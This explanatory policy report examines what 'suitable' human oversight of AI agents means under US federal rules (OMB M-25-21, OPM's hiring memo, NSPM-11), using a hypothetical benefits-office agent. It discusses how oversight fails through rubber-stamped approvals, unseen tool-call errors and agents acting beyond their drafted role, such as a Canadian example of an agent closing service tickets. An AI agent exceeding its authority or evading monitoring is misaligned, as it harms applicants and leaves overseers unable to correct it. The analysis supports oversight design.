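# Human oversight standards for AI agents in government: what compliance would require and who would define it

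## What is an AI agent, and what does overseeing one mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools, such as querying a database, changing a record or sending a message. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, limit, correct and stop what an AI system does, and answer for it. US federal agencies must provide "suitable" human oversight for high-impact uses of AI, broadly those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This requirement comes from M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues government-wide instructions. The memorandum does not define suitable oversight for a system that plans and acts by itself.

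### From scoring to acting

Most AI in government produces an output and stops. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county built to assess the risk of child abuse or neglect, gives a family a score from 1 to 20. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners legal advice, some of it badly wrong. It suggested, for example, that employers could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), which discusses both examples, puts agents in a separate class because they affect their surroundings over a sequence of steps. A score or a piece of advice does damage once somebody acts on it, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

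The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes software that describes what to do from software that attempts to do it. So does *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. Conventional software can act too. A benefits program, for example, can issue a payment or a letter, but it can only follow steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, while an agent works out its steps as it goes.

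A hypothetical benefits office shows how. Its agent reads applications, requests missing documents, updates case records, and either approves a claim or refers it to a caseworker. One application might go like this:

1. The office gives the agent a goal: establish whether the application is complete and whether the applicant qualifies.
2. The language model at the agent's core writes a plan. It will confirm identity, then household, then income.
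3. The model issues a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software executes. Here the request asks a wage database for the applicant's recent earnings.
4. The result comes back to the model as new input. The database lists two employers, and the application mentions only one.
5. The model picks its next step in light of that result. It sends the applicant a letter asking for payslips from the second job and enters a deadline in the case file.

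When the payslips arrive, the cycle resumes and continues until the agent approves the claim or refers it. No programmer wrote a rule for the undeclared second job. The model reaches the database only by sending requests to the surrounding software, which executes or rejects them. An office can therefore put limits and holds around the agent without changing the model.

The example is only a little ahead of practice. The Government of Canada's list of uses for agents includes reviewing incoming applications, checking them against eligibility rules and escalating the doubtful ones, though a public servant makes the final decision. In the United States, The National Law Review (2026) describes America.gov, a federal portal launched in September 2026, as a conversational service that will let people complete government transactions. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super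 Intelligence’* mentions passport renewal and Medicare enrollment as expected additions. It is not yet clear whether an agent or an ordinary web form will carry those out.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. The Canadian guide illustrates this with the example of scheduling a meeting. Software can suggest times and leave the rest to a person, or draft an invitation for approval. With more permission, it can book the meeting and notify the user afterwards, or keep monitoring people's calendars and rebook within set constraints. The same underlying model could do any of these, depending on the permissions the office has granted, so a question about oversight always concerns a particular configuration rather than the product in general.

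### Where the person stands

People use "human in the loop" loosely, sometimes to mean any human involvement. It helps to distinguish three narrower arrangements, any of which could apply to the benefits agent.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. The agent completes its checks and proposes an approval, but the software releases no money until a caseworker agrees.

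With a human on the loop, the system acts without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, an agent might approve claims and release payments itself while a supervisor watches the cases on a screen and can halt any one or shut the agent off.

After-the-fact review brings the person in even later. At the end of the week, a reviewer samples the approved claims, reopens those that look wrong and tightens the agent's instructions. This can prevent the same mistake on later claims, but the office has already paid out that week's money.

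Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, two researchers on AI oversight, have proposed a more precise way to draw these distinctions. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), their scheme defines a person in the loop as part of the process, which can't produce an output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. Periodic review is therefore on-the-loop oversight with a delay. The paper concludes that a person who approves every output acts as a gate, and that a gate provides no oversight if approval is routine.

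This seems right about rubber-stamping but too strong as a definition. A caseworker who opens the file, spots the wrong wage record and refuses to approve has corrected the agent, whatever the diagram calls her position. It does follow that an approval step alone is poor evidence that anyone is correcting the agent.

A person's position in the process also determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call. A supervisor might sensibly approve "verify income, then decide" and never learn that the agent ran the wage query on the wrong Social Security number.

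It can also be unclear who is running the process. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), many systems labeled "human in the loop" would be better described as "AI in the loop," because people make the decisions and the software supplies information. If the benefits agent only summarizes files, the caseworker runs the case. If the agent runs the cases and calls on her for exceptions, decision authority has shifted to the agent, even though her screen looks much the same.

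People can also exercise control before the agent starts. An office can set authority limits, which list the actions, data, systems and thresholds within which the agent may act without asking. The benefits agent might be allowed to approve claims up to a certain sum, forbidden to change bank details, and required to refer any case where two records conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats setting such limits as a form of oversight in its own right. It starts from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account, in which the supervisor of an automated process plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result. Greater autonomy leaves less room for monitoring, so more of the work has to happen in planning and teaching beforehand and in learning afterwards. The paper presents limits set in advance as a complement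 to live intervention, since they specify when the agent must stop and call a person.

### Why agents strain review designed for single outputs

A reviewer can check a risk score by comparing one number with one file, but to check one case from the benefits agent, she may have to follow twenty steps, each with its own query, result and choice of what to do next. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

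Baum and colleagues describe the resulting problem. Reviewing every action removes the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent, but reviewing only the overall pattern is too coarse, because some harms become visible only after many individually harmless actions add up. Their argument is philosophical and does not establish how often this problem occurs in real offices. Many of an agent's steps, such as opening a file, are trivial and need no approval, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

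Oversight is harder when an agent's actions have effects in other systems. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent meant only to draft replies to service requests. In the ticketing system, certain replies automatically mark a request as resolved, so during a surge of work the agent begins closing cases, and some clients receive incomplete service. Each draft might pass inspection, and a reviewer reading only the drafts would not see that the ticketing system was closing cases in response.

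Then there is arithmetic. Suppose that each step of a case succeeds 99% of the time and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 20 steps succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So about 18 cases in every 100 contain at least one wrong step. The chance of getting every step right falls to about 61% at 50 steps and about 37% at 100. To get 99% of 20-step cases entirely right, the agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

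Over 20 steps, the independence assumption matters less than one might expect. If every step has an overall success rate of 99%, the share of cases without errors must lie between 80%, where no two errors fall in the same case, and 99%, where all the errors fall in the same cases. The independent figure, 82%, is near the bottom of that range. It matters more whether the agent notices and repairs its own mistakes, which would raise the share above 82%, or whether an early mistake corrupts later steps, so that they succeed less than 99% of the time and the share falls. Mitchell and colleagues report the second pattern, in which an agent calls a tool with the wrong parameters or misstates what the tool returned, and the mistake affects later steps in the plan. Even when a wrong step doesn't lead to a wrong decision, it may leave a wrong entry in a record that other offices rely on.

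For these reasons, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight shifts from the single decision to the process, and that officials must be able to monitor and constrain an agent while it runs. A reviewer who sees only the finished approval letter may find nothing wrong with it, even if the agent made a mistake in producing it.

### Why government is a special case

If a retailer's agent sends the wrong parcel, the customer can get a refund or shop elsewhere, but a benefits applicant has no other office to go to. The office's decision also determines what she is legally entitled to receive. An agent can harm her without refusing her claim. If it sends a document request to an old address and records a deadline, her case may lapse before a caseworker looks at it. If it approves too large a payment, she may later face a demand for repayment.

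Officials can do these things to people only because the law gives them the power. Software holds no office, so an official must answer for what it does in the agency's name. Rystrøm and colleagues treat it as a core value of public administration that a public action can be attributed to a particular actor who can answer for it. They add that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected, who can then contest them.

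An agent complicates both duties. Responsibility spreads across a long process with no obvious moment of decision. Giving reasons is also harder, because a language model can always generate an explanation, but that explanation may not reflect what produced the result. If an applicant is told that her income exceeds the limit when the real cause was a mismatched wage record several steps earlier, she can hardly appeal effectively. Even if the agent never made a mistake, the office would still owe her a true account of the decision and the name of somebody responsible for it.

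### The change from "AI" to "SI", and what kind of rule it is

Anyone looking for federal rules on AI agents and their oversight now has to search for both "AI" and "SI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, leaves earlier regulations, presidential actions and contracts unchanged, and gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute. The same benefits agent is therefore SI in a new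 agency policy and AI in an older one. As Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes, the new term invites confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at everything.

The meaning could still change, because the order gave the President's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that only Congress can enact such a definition and that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public. As of early December, no proposal appears to have been published.

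Legally, the order and M-25-21 are both instructions to agencies. Executive branch officials must follow the order, but under section 4(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A binding rule, meaning a statute or a regulation with the force of law, has legal effect beyond the chain of command but is harder to make. In November 2026 Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the commission's staff could issue guidance and question companies' filings, but that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis.

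Guidance is advice on how to do something well or how to meet a duty that comes from elsewhere. For example, the Canadian guide on agents tells departments to check separately whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. A voluntary standard sets out a common method or benchmark that organizations may adopt. NIST mostly works on voluntary standards. NIST (2026) bases its inquiry into agent security on its statutory functions of developing best practices and helping industry improve its products, neither of which gives it authority to impose requirements.

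A standard can move from one of these categories to another. Arnold & Porter describe how a voluntary commitment can become a contract term, a measure of reasonable care or the first draft of a regulation. A standard for overseeing the benefits agent could begin as advice and end up binding the office, even if no one intended that.

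## What do federal rules require now, and what do they leave undefined?

A federal benefits office must now follow M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB sent to every executive department and agency on 3 April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from March 2024. OMB wrote the new memorandum mainly to speed up adoption, and much of it is about removing "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", but it also requires safeguards for the uses that could do the most harm.

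AI agents fall within the scope of M-25-21, although the word "agents" appears in it only in a reference to biological agents. OMB counts fully autonomous systems as AI, whether or not a person oversees them. It also adopts a statutory definition that includes "an intelligent software agent" able to plan and act toward a goal. The memorandum exempts software that only follows rules people wrote for it, so it covers the benefits agent but not a conventional program that issues benefits by fixed steps.

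### When a use counts as high-impact

The oversight duty applies only to high-impact AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These are:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
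- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure and public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB does not define "principal basis", but it notes in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive decision process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the result. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already used this latitude, advising that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

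OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human approver does not take a use out of that category. But an agent's status can depend on how carefully a caseworker reviews the file, because if she reads all of it and reaches her own view, the agent's output may no longer be a principal basis for the decision.

OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact. They include traffic control, medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments and decisions about federal employment. One group covers handling applications for critical federal benefits, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud, which is close to what the benefits agent does.

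The presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so an office must first decide whether its AI does so, which is the hardest part of the definition. In M-24-10, OMB presumed that AI affected rights or safety if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. An agent that assembles a case file without deciding the claim would have met that test more easily than the "principal basis" test.

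An agency can also rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact. Under M-25-21, an official who concludes that a use is not high-impact must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The CAIO can reverse that decision at any time. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make the decision, after a documented risk assessment.

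### The seven minimum practices and their exceptions

Once a use is high-impact, OMB requires the agency to do the following:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
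3. Monitor the AI after deployment, with periodic human review "where feasible".
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, using training specific to that system.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

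Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". That duty is strict, but OMB does not have to approve uses beforehand, so each agency is the first judge of its own compliance. It is fairly easy to tell whether an office has completed an impact assessment, but much harder to conclude that its oversight is unsuitable and the agent must therefore stop, unless nobody is watching the agent at all.

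Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be of limited scale and duration, and the agency's Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months for a pilot.

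This exemption matters for agents because an office's first agent will probably be a pilot. The benefits office could let a pilot agent approve real applicants' claims with whatever oversight the office found practicable. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, identifies the exemption as new. In M-24-10, OMB encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but its exclusion for testing covered only controlled conditions, not ordinary real-world use.

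A CAIO can also waive a practice for a particular system. After a risk assessment specific to that system and its context, the CAIO must find in writing that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The test is worded the same in both memoranda, although Langevin describes the current one as more permissive than the 2024 one.

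The waiver may hardly matter for human oversight. A benefits office that wants to supervise its agent less could ask for a waiver, defend it to OMB and publish the reasons, but it needs no waiver if it concludes that less supervision is suitable.

### The oversight clause, phrase by phrase

OMB's oversight practice in M-25-21, section 4(b)(v), consists of two sentences and a footnote. The first sentence requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases".

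The words "must ensure" make this an obligation for the agency, even if a vendor built the agent. The next words suggest three separate tasks: watching, being able to change what happens, and answering for it. OMB defines none of these terms, although it does define "model weight" and "customer experience". The clause's heading calls for "additional" human oversight without giving a baseline.

"Suitable for high-impact use cases" could mean oversight fit for high-impact AI as a class, which would imply some common minimum, or oversight fitted to each use. The second reading has better support, since OMB reminds agencies elsewhere that risk management should be proportionate to the risk from the intended use. On that reading, a payment agent needs closer supervision than one that sorts mail, but the agency decides how much closer.

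The judgment may fall to a program manager. OMB wants trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and it encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the program's results. Such a manager knows the work well but may also have a backlog that the agent would clear. The independent reviewer of the impact assessment must point out gaps, and the manager must see those comments before signing, but OMB gives the reviewer no veto.

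The second sentence of the clause requires agencies to ensure an "appropriate" fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A fail-safe is a mechanism that limits the damage when something goes wrong. The condition about existing practices is odd because those practices were developed for older software. An office that has never needed a fail-safe for its case system could argue that its practices don't require one.

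It is also unclear what a fail-safe would do for an agent that handles office work. A machine can often stop safely by cutting its power and coming to rest. But if the benefits agent stops after sending a document request, the applicant's deadline keeps running. A safe stop would also have to suspend the deadline and pass the case to a person.

Footnote 31 gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still work out appropriate oversight and accountability. So M-25-21 does not require a human in the loop for every high-impact action. OMB never states that a person must approve an action whenever there is time, and a footnote about emergencies is a weak basis for inferring that rule.

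### What OMB dropped in 2025

The footnote comes word for word from M-24-10, where it makes more sense. The oversight practice there began with a different duty. OMB required agencies to examine their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses and identify what the AI could not decide or do without extra human involvement. If a person could not realistically step in at once, the situation the footnote illustrated, the agency had to provide a fail-safe.

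M-25-21 drops the duty to identify those decisions and actions but keeps a fail-safe rule. The 2024 rule required a fail-safe when a person could not step in quickly enough, whereas the new one requires it when the fail-safe itself is practicable and fits existing practices. The new rule can therefore apply even when a person is able to intervene. But the 2024 duty was firmer for agents that act too fast for anyone to stop, which is where a fail-safe matters most.

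The duty missing from the current rules would have suited agents well. It would have required the benefits office to review what its agent can do and record which actions need a person's involvement, such as refusing a claim or changing bank details. That record would be close to a set of authority limits, which OMB required in outline before agents were common in government.

But the 2024 text did not define suitable oversight either. OMB let each agency decide which actions belonged on the list and what the additional oversight would be, so an agency could have written a very short list. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and OMB replaced the memorandum four months later.

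Training requirements for overseers have also changed. M-24-10 required training to help operators combat automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The current requirement covers interpreting the output, acting on it and managing risks, but doesn't mention automation bias. OMB had also required agencies to have a human review each use at least once a year, with new testing in real conditions, and to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The current seven practices include neither requirement in that form. An applicant who doesn't know that an agent handled her case is less likely to ask for a person to review it.

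### How a chain of actions strains the definition

OMB defines high-impact AI in terms of an output and a decision or action based on it. This works for a risk score, but the benefits agent produces an output at every step, and many of those outputs are instructions to other software.

An application can lapse because an agent wrote to an old address and set a deadline, even though nobody decided to refuse the claim. Neither the letter nor the deadline looked like a decision with legal effect when the agent produced it. OMB anticipated something like this in a section on how risks arise, which includes AI that "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action", but its definition of high-impact AI has no equivalent wording. The appeals practice covers "AI-enabled decisions", so an office could tell the applicant that there is no decision to appeal.

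If an agency assesses each of an agent's tool calls separately, most will look too minor to be high-impact, even if together they determine the result. If it assesses the whole job, the agent is high-impact from the first query to the last letter. The text better supports assessing the whole job, because OMB attaches the practices to "use cases", and an agency could otherwise avoid the practices altogether by dividing a process into steps. Under this reading the agent is covered, but the office must still decide what suitable oversight means for twenty steps of very different importance, such as a wage query and a payment.

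The case is harder when an agent gathers the records and writes a summary but a caseworker decides the claim. The office could say that her decision rests on the wage records and that the agent only fetched them. But she sees only the records the agent fetched, so if it missed a second employer, she probably will too. Under the present wording, an office could defend either answer, that her decision rests on the records or that it rests on the agent's output.

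The 2024 memorandum had much the same weakness, because its definition of rights-impacting AI also depended on a "principal basis". Only its definition of safety-impacting AI extended to AI whose output "produces an action". That wording fits agents better, but a benefits agent mainly affects rights.

### What is undefined for an agent

The table sets out what the benefits office would need to know to design its oversight, and how far M-25-21 provides it.

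| Question | What M-25-21 provides | What the office must settle itself |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need a person? | No rule, and no duty to make a list | Whether the agent may approve claims, close cases or change bank details alone |
| When must the person act? | Footnote 31 accepts that prior approval is sometimes impracticable | Whether review comes before each payment, during the run or in a weekly sample |
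| What must the person see? | Traceability in monitoring, "where possible" | Whether to show the final letter, a summary or every query and result |
| How competent must they be? | Periodic training and assessment of operators, with training specific to the system | Whether overseers must know benefits law, and what an assessment must test |
| How much time do they need? | Nothing | How many cases one reviewer can handle in a day |
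| What can they stop? | "Intervention", and a fail-safe when practicable | Whether they can halt one action, one case or the whole agent, and who restarts it |
| What proves that it worked? | Documentation of the practice, which OMB can request | How often reviewers must catch the agent's errors |

The last gap makes the others harder to notice. The testing practice concerns the AI, and although the training practice requires agencies to assess operators, OMB does not specify what an assessment should cover or require agencies to measure how often reviewers catch errors. An office could have good test results for the agent, training records for its staff and a named supervisor, and still not know whether that supervisor would notice a query on the wrong Social Security number.

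OMB had not filled these gaps by 24 June 2026, when its list of memoranda included none on AI agents. The only later memorandum on that list with AI in its title, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is about buying large language models. It requires contract terms on unbiased output and a way for staff to report violations, which helps with a model's written output but not with an agent's actions.

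### Should OMB have left the term open?

There are good reasons for a broad term. The 15 presumed categories include both asylum assessments and fire safety systems. Requiring human approval before a system acts protects an asylum seeker but could dangerously delay a sprinkler. Technology also changes faster than memoranda. If OMB had defined oversight in 2025 as the approval of outputs, agencies would now be applying that definition to agents that produce hundreds of outputs.

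The administration also saw detailed requirements themselves as an obstacle. In the White House (2025) announcement, Lynne Parker of its science and technology office said the memorandum would remove unnecessary restrictions and let agencies work more efficiently. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI.

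Staffing is a more practical concern. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, called a constant human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would have agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and only in an agency with strong risk management. But at the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency was taking that approach, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

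Neither official was interpreting M-25-21, but both approaches could pass as "suitable" under it. Two agencies could buy the same agent for similar work and both document compliance, even if one had a person approve every consequential action and the other had a person read reports. OMB wanted agencies to have the flexibility to match oversight to the risks of the work. But Rojas's approach was based partly on a shortage of staff, which doesn't reduce the risk to an applicant.

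Langevin makes a broader version of this objection. She expects well-funded agencies to build adequate safeguards while smaller ones struggle, including some whose systems most affect low-income people. She accepts that agencies need room to assess risks in their own fields, but argues that the procedure for managing those risks should be consistent. An earlier study she cites could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI authorities, which gives some reason to doubt that agencies should be left to organize themselves.

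Her distinction seems the right one for oversight. Varied uses and changing technology are good arguments against one approval rule for the whole government, but weaker arguments against making each agency write down which actions its agent may not take alone, who reviews them and how the agency knows the review works. The answers could differ between agencies and change as the agents do. The 2024 duty had this form, at least for the first item, so OMB could restore it without defining "suitable" in detail. Writing the list would take staff time, and a poor one might give false comfort, but an office that cannot write one probably shouldn't be running the agent.

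### Who is outside these duties

Even a precise definition in M-25-21 would not cover every government AI agent. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices but does not require them to. The memorandum also excludes any AI that is part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory, but the minimum practices apply to its high-impact AI outside national security systems, such as an agent that decides a civilian employee's pay.

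The definition of "agency" covers only the federal executive branch, so it excludes states, Congress and the courts. It also excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, territorial governments, the District of Columbia's government, and government-owned facilities that contractors run, such as some national laboratories. The memorandum does not govern basic or applied research unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application for an agency.

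A larger group of agents, such as those that book travel or draft internal reports, is not high-impact and needs none of the seven practices. OMB advised agencies to adopt a policy on generative AI with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms", which would cover agents built on language models. But it said only that agencies "should" do this, and it left "adequate" undefined too.

OMB's memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for anyone else, so an applicant cannot rely on it alone to demand a human caseworker.

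### The national security memorandum of June 2026

For national security systems, the main recent document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It replaces the previous administration's memorandum and, like M-25-21, its first aim is faster adoption of AI. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for it.

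The operative provisions use other terms. They require AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and a system counts as controllable if people can watch its operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

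The definition of controllability is more specific than anything on oversight in M-25-21. It covers monitoring of both how a system operates and what results, which suits an agent whose finished work can hide a mistake made along the way. But it requires only that monitoring be possible, so a system could meet the definition even if nobody monitored it.

The White House also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that noticed such an agent misbehaving could warn the agency but could not switch the agent off without approval, so agencies will need staff who can do so.

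Two further documents were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether officials have completed them. One is an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "suitable". The other is a policy on AI in national security systems, which OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems must issue. The White House says this policy should match the rules for other systems, such as M-25-21, as closely as is appropriate, but does not require it. If OMB and the committee copy M-25-21's oversight clause unchanged, the national security agencies will have the same undefined duty as the benefits office.

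## How are federal agencies interpreting the requirement?

The most detailed federal account of what a human reviewer should do is a memorandum on hiring from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to department heads on 27 August 2026 to explain how M-25-21 applies to recruitment. Kupor (2026) suggests that agencies may be making hiring slower and worse by failing to adopt AI. OPM consulted OMB on the analysis but presents it as its own view, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

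OPM was trying to reassure agencies. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, writes that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames this partly on incentives, because an HR employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse while others benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

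### Independent review and ratification

The minimum practices apply only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. In OPM's view, it generally isn't if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Kupor adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, because the official's own review must supply the reasons for the decision. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so an agency has to examine what actually justified the decision and can't rely on a signature alone.

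Résumé screening shows how much depends on the official. Suppose an agency receives 300 applications for a job that requires a year of relevant experience. Its software finds the relevant lines in each résumé, compares them with the requirement and writes a summary. For one applicant, it counts only seven months.

An HR specialist doing an independent review opens the résumé as well as the software's summary. She sees that the software skipped an earlier job because of its unusual title, adds that job's eight months of experience and finds the applicant qualified. She records the lines she relied on. OPM would generally not consider this use high-impact if the software identifies the documents behind each result and the specialist can open them. The agency must also check a sample of the software's results for accuracy, paying particular attention to those that would remove someone from consideration.

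A specialist who ratifies the AI's output reads only the summary, accepts its finding of seven months and rejects the applicant. Kupor says the AI's output is then a principal basis for the decision, despite the nominal review, and the agency must apply the minimum practices. He reaches the same conclusion if an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's.

Both specialists may have used the same software and signed the same form, but an auditor could check how long each took. At ten minutes per application, 300 applications take 50 hours. If the log shows that a specialist finished in five hours, she spent an average of one minute on each and probably didn't read many résumés. OPM sets no minimum time and doesn't require agencies to record how often officials disagree with the AI. But its model wording for a determination commits the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that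 the review isn't working as documented.

That commitment matters because a use can become high-impact without any change to the software. Specialists who check its output carefully at first may be approving it with little scrutiny six months later, and the agency would then be running a high-impact use without the required safeguards. The agency would find out only if someone examined how the specialists were working.

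OPM is stricter about scores. An official who certifies a ranking must be able to trace each score to the applicant's answers and to the crediting plan, the agency's guide for rating applicants. A score that nobody can trace is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if a person certifies it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step. But he worried that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact, and he considered applicant evaluation the most striking example. This worry is fair, since a summary influences what even a careful specialist looks for in a résumé. However, an agency that met all of OPM's conditions would review applications more thoroughly than M-25-21 explicitly requires for high-impact uses.

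The OPM memorandum's detailed description of human review explains how a use can fall outside the high-impact category, where the duty of suitable oversight doesn't apply. For uses that remain high-impact, Kupor refers agencies back to the minimum practices. OPM has therefore explained what "principal basis" means but not what makes oversight "suitable". Its model waiver even lists human review among the controls that could compensate for waiving a minimum practice.

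### What the test implies for an agent

Kupor's examples involve software that drafts, summarizes, scores or flags but does not act by itself, and the memorandum covers only hiring. Applying the test to the benefits agent is therefore an inference. The natural way to apply it is to ask, for each action that affects an applicant, whether an official reviewed the record and adopted the decision as her own.

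| What the benefits agent does | Who adopts the action | Likely result under OPM's test |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches records for a caseworker, who reads the whole file and decides | The caseworker | Generally not a principal basis |
| Proposes a refusal, which a caseworker approves from the summary | The caseworker, but only formally | Principal basis |
| Approves and pays a claim within its authority limits | Nobody | Principal basis |
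| Requests a document and sets a deadline, after which the case lapses | Nobody | Principal basis, if the office recognizes the lapse as an action with a significant effect |

OPM's treatment of scoring suggests that an official doesn't adopt an agent's payments just by approving its rules beforehand. In scoring, the official certifies the crediting plan in advance but must also review the results it produces. If the same reasoning applies to benefits, an agent that pays small claims under signed rules is still high-impact. The office could run it, but would need the minimum practices, including suitable oversight.

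Kupor also discusses AI that checks a hiring file for missing documents before a final job offer. The absence of a flag can't replace the official's own certification. The benefits agent decides which cases to refer to a caseworker, so the same problem arises when it doesn't refer a case. If it doesn't flag a conflict between two wage records, that is not evidence that the records agree.

OPM's test works less well when the agent assembles the file, because the file may contain only what the agent found. In hiring, the applicant usually submits the documents, so the official can at least check the summary against them. An equivalent check on the benefits agent would have to cover where it searched and what it failed to retrieve.

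### Homeland Security's directive and its waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own standing rules for AI in Directive 139-08. It issued the first version in January 2025, before M-25-21, and a revision took effect in September 2026. The directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, which fall outside M-25-21's requirements.

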